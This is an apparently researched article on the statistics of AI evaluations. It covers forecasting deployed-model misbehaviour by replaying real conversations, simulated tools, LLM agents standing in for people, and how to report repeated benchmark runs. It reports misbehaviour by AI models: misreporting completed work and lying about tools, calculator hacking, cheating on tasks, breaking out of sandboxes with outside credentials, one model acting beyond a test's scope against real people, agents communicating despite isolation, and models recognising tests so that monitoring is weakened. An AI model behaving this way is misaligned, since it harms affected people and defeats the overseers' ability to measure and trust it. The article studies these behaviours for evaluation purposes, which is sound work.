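For GPT-5.4, an audit of the 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. The team had registered in advance that such a result would mean no new misbehaviour was more common than about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 700,000 conversations should contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than 10 is very small. The conclusion also assumes that the auditor never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and the evidence for that comes from only one, fairly common behaviour.

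A sample of this size is too small to forecast much rarer disasters. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for that afterwards. But if a new model has abilities that none of the old conversations draw on, reweighting those conversations won't show how it uses the abilities.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. After the release, the researchers could separate the two. They had GPT-5.4 reply again to openings from its own real conversations. Call the rate of some behaviour in these replies A. Then

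forecast / real rate = (A / real rate) × (forecast / A).

The first ratio compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures the error from the simulated environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations, so it measures the error from changed use. The two errors can cancel out. For example, if the simulation halves the rate of a behaviour but old conversations produce it twice as often as new ones, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

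The largest forecast errors came mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so changes in use can account for a factor of at most 2.5, and the environment for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the real product, a difference they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask next year. But the diagnosis requires conversations with the new model, so a developer can't make it before release.

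The rates being forecast also change while a model is in use. The researchers compared weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 while each was in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from one model to the next. A new model made more difference than the passing weeks only among the largest changes. Some of the variation over time came from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions and other settings, and some presumably came from users. The researchers can't tell how much each contributed.

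The real rate of a behaviour drifts over time, which weakens the comparison between forecast and outcome because there is no single rate to compare with. The GPT-5.4 figures cover days 7 to 21 after release, and a forecast that was right for that period could be wrong later. The researchers drew their old conversations from a long period to cover a wide range of uses, but they now think the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

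This check also cannot detect errors that the grader makes at the same rate in the forecast and in real use. If the grader misses half of all cases in both, the forecast will look perfectly calibrated even though the true rate is twice the forecast. For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to determine what the model knew, and this method may stop working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models, some faster than they expected.

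### Simulating tools

An agent's conversation can't simply resume in the middle, because the agent's next action may depend on files, databases and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk the harm the forecast is meant to anticipate. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes the result the real tool would probably have returned.

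A language model working only from the conversation does this badly. The researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any error at the time
- a copy of the code as it stood then, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and the results they produced
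- read-only access to network services

The test of the simulator used about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

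The judge's failure to find a difference doesn't prove there was none. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and might share blind spots about what real tool output looks like. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates when replayed in the simulator and in its real runs, which is more direct evidence that the simulator is realistic. The team also used the simulator to forecast GPT-5.5's misbehaviour, but the study doesn't compare those forecasts with what GPT-5.5 went on to do. So there is still no published test of whether a new model's behaviour with simulated tools predicts its behaviour with real ones, which would matter most to someone deploying an agent.

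### Forecasts without private data

Only the developer has the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute that outsiders could use. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release. The researchers had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

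Forecasts based on WildChat missed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, slightly better than chance. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average miss on the misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

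*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the comparison to five models. Ninety-five percent of its forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts with that margin of error can distinguish a behaviour that appears in one reply in a hundred from one that appears in one in a hundred thousand, but they can't show whether a new model shows a behaviour twice as often as the last. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, so old conversations can provoke a fault that no model had when those conversations took place.

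The forecasts were worst for the six behaviours most connected with agent work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the raw errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. They also give an average miss of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, including those six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. A few ratios based on almost no cases could produce the figure of 37. Whatever the exact size of the gap, larger errors on agent-related behaviours are not surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

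Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented conversations that tempt a model to misbehave, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. That is remarkable for two such different tests, but it only compares one test with another. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both may mostly reflect common faults, such as complying too readily. For models from companies other than OpenAI, they had no private data to check the ranking against real use.

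### When the model recognises a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or not. They checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which is a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the reply.

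| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

All three rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The clues in conventional tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The mistakes about real conversations mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

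One reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that failing tools and other surprises also make models mention tests, in real use as well as in simulation. A simulation in which the tools never fail could therefore produce less evaluation awareness than real use, so a low rate of evaluation awareness doesn't by itself prove that a simulation is realistic.

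Newer models think about tests much more often than older ones do. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which reported on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's own audits of the same model gave 43%, but they counted only transcripts in which signs of test awareness inside the model appeared to connect to a particular choice. The two figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does.

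cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the 43% is up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. That effect is what a forecast needs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate will be

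0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%.

If the agent hardly ever suspects a test in real use, the rate there will be close to 10%. More runs would only measure the 1.36% more precisely. An evaluator also can't rely on just the 4% of runs without suspicion, since the situation in those runs was probably unusually ordinary, and 1,000 runs would supply only 40 of them.

The numbers are invented, and the effect could go the other way. In one AISI evaluation, an earlier model, Mythos 5, went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied simulated versions of that evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people involved were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). A model that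 believes nothing is real can act more recklessly, and tests would then overstate the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing such attacks, because the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Later models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being in a test. Evaluators can't tell which from the frequency of bad runs alone, since either would reduce it. To separate the two, they would have to vary how much the situation looks like a test and keep everything else the same.

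### Agents that were not isolated

Evaluators usually start every run in a separate environment and treat the results as independent, but separate environments don't guarantee independence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them.

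When agents can exchange information, one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do. An evaluator may still record a thousand results, but even a weak correlation between them means they provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent runs.

Communication between agents also makes disagreement unreliable as a warning sign. Agreement among ten agents is some evidence for their answer if they reached it separately, but no more than a single run would provide if the other nine copied it from the first. A success rate measured on agents that shared what they learned describes the group, and it may be too high or too low for a company that uses one agent at a time. Detecting communication requires inspecting network traffic and shared files, because a list of successes and failures doesn't show whether the agents shared information.

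### Published rates that nobody has checked against use

Most published rates of misbehaviour come from tests designed to provoke it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

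With only 25 scenarios, the smaller rates are hard to interpret. If each scenario gets the same number of runs, an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%. Its rate in real use would depend on how often that situation comes up, and a different set of 25 scenarios might have given a rate of zero. Results for each scenario would show whether a low rate comes from just one of them. A single scenario can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, since an agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs must do so in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

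Anthropic ran a different test, in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) gives rates of 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The fall from 39% is too large to be noise in any test of reasonable size. But each model would need about 60,000 independent scenarios before the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% reached the usual threshold for significance.

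The similarity between Anthropic's 3.1% and Gray Swan's 4.1% is probably a coincidence, even though the two products are the same underlying model with extra safeguards in Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gray Swan's test counts cheating on tasks, while Anthropic's counts reaching outside a sandbox, and each rate depends on how strongly the test's scenarios encourage the behaviour. If Gray Swan replaced half its scenarios with ones that offered no way to cheat, every rate would fall by roughly half without any change in the models.

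Rates from real use are far lower. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is at least 300 times lower than the 3.1% for its successor in the weakened sandbox, yet the two needn't conflict. The rate in use is roughly

(share of use that offers the opportunity) × (rate of misbehaviour when it does).

If a model has a way out of the sandbox in one completion in 1,000 and takes it 3.1% of the time, the rate in use is 0.0031%, which is below 0.01%. A rate below 0.01% would also fit a model that takes every opportunity but has one only once in 20,000 completions. The second model would be much more dangerous to a customer whose work often presents such opportunities.

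Monitoring can also miss cases. AISI describes its rates of detected cheating as lower bounds for this reason, even after tuning its monitor against known examples. Test rates may also be too low if the model holds back when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The Gray Swan and Anthropic figures can rank models on those scenarios, but they can't forecast how often customers will see the misbehaviour until someone measures how often real work offers the same opportunities for it. The companies that run these models could measure this by sampling real agent runs, having a grader mark those in which cheating or leaving the sandbox was possible, and publishing the proportion marked along with the rate of misbehaviour among them.

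## Repeated simulations in which agents stand in for people

When OpenAI replayed old conversations to forecast how a new model would behave, it ran the same model that people would later use. Market researchers, pollsters and social scientists instead use agents to stand in for customers, voters or officials. They treat the share of runs with a given outcome as the chance that real people would produce it. However precisely they measure that share, it helps only if the agents behave as people do.

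### A precise answer about the wrong voters

Kang (2026) simulated six South Korean elections in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*. Each simulation had 5,000 agents, with ages, provinces and education levels from census records and political leanings from survey data. A Qwen model voted as each agent. In the simulated 2017 presidential election, Moon Jae-in won 71.3% of the vote (95% interval 70.0% to 72.5%), compared with 41.1% in the real election.

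Kang calculated the interval by resampling the 5,000 simulated votes, so it reflects only random variation in which agents were chosen and how they answered. Using a million agents would have narrowed it from about ±1.25 points to ±0.09 without changing the 30-point error.

The error is easier to miss when the result is given as a chance of winning. In the simulation of South Korea's 2024 parliamentary election, the conservatives beat the Democratic Party by 50.0% to 47.0%. With this many voters, a three-point lead is about twice its standard error, so the conservatives would come first in about 98% of repeated simulations with new agents. In the real election, they lost by 5.5 points. The 98% would correctly describe the simulation, but it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the agents vote like Koreans.

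Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, separate sampling randomness from this mismatch. In one of their examples, the true average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6. Suppose these are the shares of students who can solve a problem. With k simulated students, the expected squared error is

(0.6 − 0.4)² + (0.6 × 0.4)/k = 0.04 + 0.24/k.

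The typical error is 25 percentage points with ten simulated students and 20 with a thousand, and it never falls below 20. Adding students makes the textbook 95% interval less reliable, because it narrows around the wrong number. With more than about 23 students, the interval misses the true value more than half the time.

Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers. They use questions that people have already answered to find the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still contain the human average often enough. After an adjustment for the intervals' added width, that number estimates how many human respondents the model is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on American opinion questions. On school mathematics, each of the eight models they tested was worth about 20 or fewer. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones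 may do better, but anyone with suitable human answers can repeat the measurement. The result applies only to new questions that resemble the ones used to measure it.

The choice of model and prompt adds uncertainty that repeated runs of one set-up can't show. For the 2025 presidential election, Qwen's error was 11.8 points in favour of the progressive candidate, while that of EXAONE, a Korean model, was 17.2 points in the conservative direction. When Kang rewrote the description of the 2017 race, the simulated share for Ahn Cheol-soo, a minor candidate, rose from 0.9% to 18.8%, close to the actual 21.4%. But Kang already knew the result, and a forecaster in 2017 wouldn't have known which description to trust.

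*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends systematically varying how a simulation is set up, since small changes can lead to large differences when agents interact. This is a sensible minimum, but it can't expose a bias that all the set-ups share. Researchers need human data to detect that.

### Simulated people are too alike

A simulation can get the average right but the frequencies badly wrong. Suppose real customers would pay $50 for a product on average, with a standard deviation of $20, while the agents have the same average but a standard deviation of $12. If both follow a bell curve, 6.7% of the customers would pay more than $80, but only 0.6% of the agents would. A weather ensemble with too little spread has the same fault.

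Simulated people usually vary less than real people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer the new questions as that person. The answers of these "digital twins" had a lower standard deviation than the participants' answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140. The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they imitated (0.252).

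Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these results and three other datasets, dividing the simulated standard deviation by the human one for each question. The median ratio was 0.63 for the data of Peng and colleagues, 0.58 and 0.49 for two of the other datasets, and 0.99 for an American election survey, where the analysis covered only four questions. In advertising research, *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) found ratios below 1 in all twelve combinations it tested, and below 0.5 whenever the agents had no evidence from earlier studies. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found 20 to 300 times less variability in agents than in humans.

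Many researchers don't check whether their simulated agents vary as much as people do. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies from leading conferences and highly cited papers. Fourteen compared their results with some form of human data. All fourteen looked at averages, but only nine looked at spread, and most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for predicting common answers and so pushes it towards an "average persona".

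Repeated runs of one model vary around a single judgment, so they don't reproduce the variety among people, who hold different judgments. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and a Llama model to judge people's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only", on a scale from 1 to 5. The model answered each version of each question 20 times at temperature 1.0. It gave the "only" sentences a 5 every time, while the human average was 4.31. On a subset of the sentences, its answers stayed nearly the same at every temperature from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature has little effect when nearly all the probability is on one answer.

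Fine-tuning a model on human answers can restore the spread. In Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis, it raised the median ratio from 63% to 93% for the digital twins. But the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting how particular people would react to particular questions. Those reactions accounted for 4.3 percentage points of the variation the model explained before fine-tuning and 1.7 afterwards. Fine-tuning might still help a company estimate how many customers would pay more than $80, because that estimate depends more on the spread than on which agent gives which answer, but it would make the model less useful for deciding which customers to approach.

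### Correcting a simulator against past behaviour

In an A/B test, a company shows two randomly chosen groups of customers different versions of something, such as a banner, and compares the results. Tests take weeks and expose some customers to the worse version, so companies would like to try out ideas on agents first. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large online shopping service. For each test, 1,000 agents received the profiles of 1,000 real participants. Every agent saw both versions, in random order, and decided whether to click.

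Hut and Masoero split the error of such a forecast into two parts:

forecast − true effect = (effect if agents replaced every customer − true effect) + (forecast − effect if agents replaced every customer).

They call the first part approximation error and the second subsampling error. Adding agents or showing each agent both versions reduces only the subsampling error. Showing each agent both versions cut standard errors by a factor of about 2.4 compared with splitting the agents into two groups.

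Approximation error was the bigger problem. The agents reacted too strongly to the differences between versions, and their average error was several times the size of a typical real effect. They picked the right direction in 70% of tests, but always picking the new version would have been right 57% of the time, and the effects were so small that a second real test would have favored the same version as the first only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero therefore don't count the 70% as clear evidence that the agents could predict individual tests.

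To correct the simulator, the researchers first have the agents predict what the same customers did before the test, when everyone saw the existing version. The raw simulator overestimated how active customers were compared with the company's records for this period. The researchers therefore fit a curve that converts its outputs into realistic rates, a method called Platt scaling. They then simulate the test itself and apply the same curve to the results for both versions.

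On 16 of the tests, the correction cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, excluding noise in the real measurements. The typical error therefore fell by a factor of about 9, which brought it close to the noise level of the real tests.

The gain may be less useful than it sounds. If agents answer only yes or no, as in the paper's example, a rising curve multiplies the estimated effect by a positive number, so it can't change which version looks better. Most of the real effects were also small, so forecasting no effect for every test would have produced a small error too. Hut and Masoero don't compare the corrected forecasts with this no-effect forecast, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed beyond the knowledge that new banners rarely matter much.

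The method also requires a record of how the same customers behaved earlier, which a company entering a new market wouldn't have. Because all the tests had already been run, Hut and Masoero knew which customers had taken part. For a future test, they would also have to predict who would take part.

### From individuals to groups

When people influence one another, too little variety can change the outcome completely. In a threshold model like the one sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, each person joins a protest once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person joins unprompted, the second follows, and eventually all 100 protest. If every threshold moves halfway towards the average, the average stays at 49.5 but the lowest threshold rises to about 25, so nobody starts.

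Wu and colleagues argue that agents needn't imitate individuals perfectly for a simulation to be useful, since very simple rules can reproduce patterns such as segregated neighbourhoods. It often matters more that the agents differ from one another as much as people do.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tests the reverse, whether accurate predictions about individuals produce accurate predictions about a group. It uses 9,455 recorded discussions, in each of which 32 language-model agents agreed or disagreed with a statement and updated their opinions over eight rounds. Itkin fitted simple statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion. One used the group's average opinion, and another added the opinions of the agent's neighbours in a network of friendly and hostile ties. Itkin then forecast the group by giving each statistical model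 only the initial opinions and having it generate all the later ones.

Information about neighbours improved the individual predictions in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test condition, and in 14 of them the gain was too large to attribute to chance. The group forecasts also improved in 14 combinations, but the gain was clear in only six. Adding the agents' past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 combinations but made no detectable difference to the group forecasts overall.

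In one combination, a Llama model on questions of opinion with unfamiliar networks, neighbour information improved the individual predictions but raised the error in the group's average opinion from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that ignored the other agents predicted individuals worst of the three, yet its group error was only 0.17. Itkin picked out this case because the reversal was so clear. A likely reason for it is that each round's errors in a group forecast become the next round's inputs, so even slight errors in the same direction can build up, while errors in random directions mostly cancel in the average.

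Itkin measured success against the behaviour of language-model agents, so a perfect score would only mean that a cheap model can replace an expensive one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared agents with people, using a South Korean panel that debated in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 agents from panel members' survey records. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes of mind. Agents that debated were not consistently closer to the panel than agents that reasoned alone.

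### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Rerunning a simulation gives true probabilities when the question is about the simulation itself. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test how well language models forecast. Its software runs a simulated world, which may be a city in an open-source version of SimCity, a game between rival civilisations, or an epidemic, and stops it at a chosen moment. The models read a report on the state of the world and estimate what will happen next. The software then replays the world from that moment 1,000 times, each with a new random seed. If a disaster strikes a city in 30 of the replays, its estimated probability is 3%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. More replays would make the estimate as exact as anyone wanted, because chance in the replays is the only uncertainty left.

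Lee and colleagues can therefore score a forecast f against the true probability q, for example by (f − q)². A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance scores 0, which is a perfect score. With a real event, the same forecast would have a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't, so the score would depend on luck. Researchers can also replay the same simulated epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign, which is impossible with a real one.

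All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in the simulated cities. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, for events with an average probability of 1.5%. The scores are somewhat unfair, because each replay starts from the complete state of the world, while the models see only a report summarising it. But this doesn't explain all the errors, since in the epidemics without vaccination, a standard formula that used only the report beat 17 of the 24 models.

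None of these probabilities is a forecast about the real world. A 3% chance of disaster in a simulated city follows from rules that programmers wrote for a game. The forecasters' habits are more likely to carry over, and Lee and colleagues found that forecasters set their 75th percentiles too low for both simulated and real events. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time. They exceeded it 56% of the time on average in forecasts made 150 turns ahead in the civilisation games, and 82% of the time in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead using historical records of measles in American states.

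The evidence on overall skill is mixed. The ranking of models correlated at 0.90 with one real-world forecasting leaderboard and 0.86 with another, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench, the real-world benchmark that the simulated one is named after. Much of the agreement may come from the models' general ability, since none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero once the researchers accounted for it. Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters on simulated worlds, which can supply any number of questions with immediate answers, but they haven't yet tested whether this improves forecasts of real events.

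## How to report repeated runs and when to look closer

Most published scores for AI agents come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues call this standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and complain that too few papers state how many runs they used. According to Mustahsan and colleagues, the original GAIA paper reported single-run accuracies with no measure of variation, and some other studies average three runs but omit confidence intervals.

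Toolathlon, ScienceIDE and AeroCopilotBench run each task three times, which is enough to show that an agent is erratic overall but reveals little about any one task.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, and this is its first best practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to "run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation", but lets them choose the number based on their budget. It also advises them to report standard errors or intervals, check automated judges against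 human graders, and keep full logs of the runs and the judging. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics as an alternative to averages.

Its use for questions about repeated runs is limited because it doesn't formally cover agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It also excludes propensity evaluations, such as forecasts of how often an agent will delete records.

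The network advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. This prevents them from tuning the agent to the tasks they report, but a score from a quarter of the tasks has twice the standard error of a score from all of them. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a big tuning set.

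The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidelines, AI 800-2, in January 2026 (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The guidelines are voluntary and cover agents as well as models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the work of Rabanser and colleagues, objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, cites the five runs per task in its own research, and asks for reports to include the variance on each task and the severity of failures.

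Developers of general-purpose models who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to running evaluations with "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility". Internal validity means roughly that the result isn't an artefact of the test, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. Evaluation teams must also have enough computing power for "re-runs". But the code's appendix on evaluations doesn't specify how many runs to make or what kind of interval to report.

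### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new agent scores higher than an old one on the same benchmark. If each agent's score has standard deviation σ between runs of the whole benchmark, its average over n runs has variance σ²/n. The difference between the two agents' averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

To count as significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For the comparison to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

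n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)², or about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

Their median standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point gain therefore takes 15.7 × (1.5/2)² = 8.8 runs per agent, which rounds up to 9. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 15.7 × (1.5/1)² = 35.3 runs, which rounds up to 36.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
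| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. An evaluator who has to estimate σ from the same nine runs needs about one more run per agent, and can't estimate it at all from a single run. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested were consistent with this, but ten runs of each are too few for a demanding check.

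With one run per agent and σ at 1.5 points, a developer would have only about a 16% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain. The measured difference would have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so the gain, if detected, would look more than twice as large as it was.

These numbers cover only the noise from repeating a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls performance on that set benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. It found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a claim about new tasks, the variance of the measured difference is

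σ_d²/N + 2σ²/n,

where N is the number of tasks and σ_d is the standard deviation, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities.

Testing both agents on the same tasks makes σ_d smaller, because a hard task usually lowers both success probabilities. Suppose each agent's success probability has a standard deviation of one third across tasks, and the two probabilities have a correlation of 0.7. With 500 tasks, the error from the choice of tasks is 1.2 points if the agents share them and 2.1 points if each agent gets its own. Even with shared tasks, a measured 2-point gain would not be significant for new tasks, however many times the developer repeated the benchmark. The developer would need about 1,300 shared tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain. Sharing tasks doesn't reduce the run noise, so the figures of 9 and 36 runs stay the same.

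When two agents each run once on the same tasks, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the agents' results differ. If, out of 500 tasks, the new agent solves 60 that the old one fails and the old one solves 45 that the new one fails, the new agent leads by 3 points. The test statistic is (|60 − 45| − 1)²/(60 + 45), or 1.9, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the lead could easily be luck. With several runs per task, an evaluator can instead use the paired bootstrap, which calculates the difference in success rate for each task and repeatedly resamples the tasks to get an interval for the average difference.

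Precision matters just as much when a developer wants to show that nothing got worse. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model doesn't need independent external evaluation. One condition is that its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Finding no significant difference doesn't establish this, because with one run each and σ at 1.5 points, the true difference could be up to 3.5 points above the measured one, at 95% confidence. With 36 runs each, it could be at most 0.6 points above. The code tells developers to allow for measurement errors with a wide safety margin, and repeated runs would let them calculate part of that margin.

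### A minimum report

The guidance and the experiments on repeated runs together suggest what a useful report should contain at a minimum.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Tasks | How many, where they came from, which version, and whether the conclusions cover other tasks |
| Runs | How many per task, on which dates, and whether the evaluator fixed the number in advance |
| Settings | Model version and provider, scaffold, tools, temperature or reasoning effort, limits on time and tokens |
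| Per-task counts | Successes and total runs for each task, with severe events listed separately |
| Intervals | An interval for each main result, and whether it allows for the choice of tasks |
| pass^k | For a stated k, next to pass@1 |
| Judge noise | How much scores change when the judge grades the same records again, and how often it agrees with people |
| Excluded runs | How many, why, and what the score would be if they counted as failures |

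Per-task counts are the most valuable item, because readers can calculate pass@1, pass^k and both kinds of variance from them. They take up one line per task and reveal differences that averages hide. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On the set about tables of data, the models answered each question more consistently than on the set about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question.

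A rate of zero needs its count too, because readers can't apply the rule of three without the number of runs.

Excluding runs can change a result more than switching models. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, fails in 10 and times out in 10. It scores 80% if timeouts count as failures and 89% if the evaluator drops them. Mustahsan and colleagues count timeouts as failures because a customer would experience them that way. A developer studying the model's reasoning might prefer to drop timeouts caused by a slow server. The report should let readers recalculate the score either way.

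Grading errors especially distort measures of an agent's self-knowledge. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. According to Princeton University's comment, removing tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench improved almost every agent's scores for predicting failure.

### Testing whether an agent is consistent

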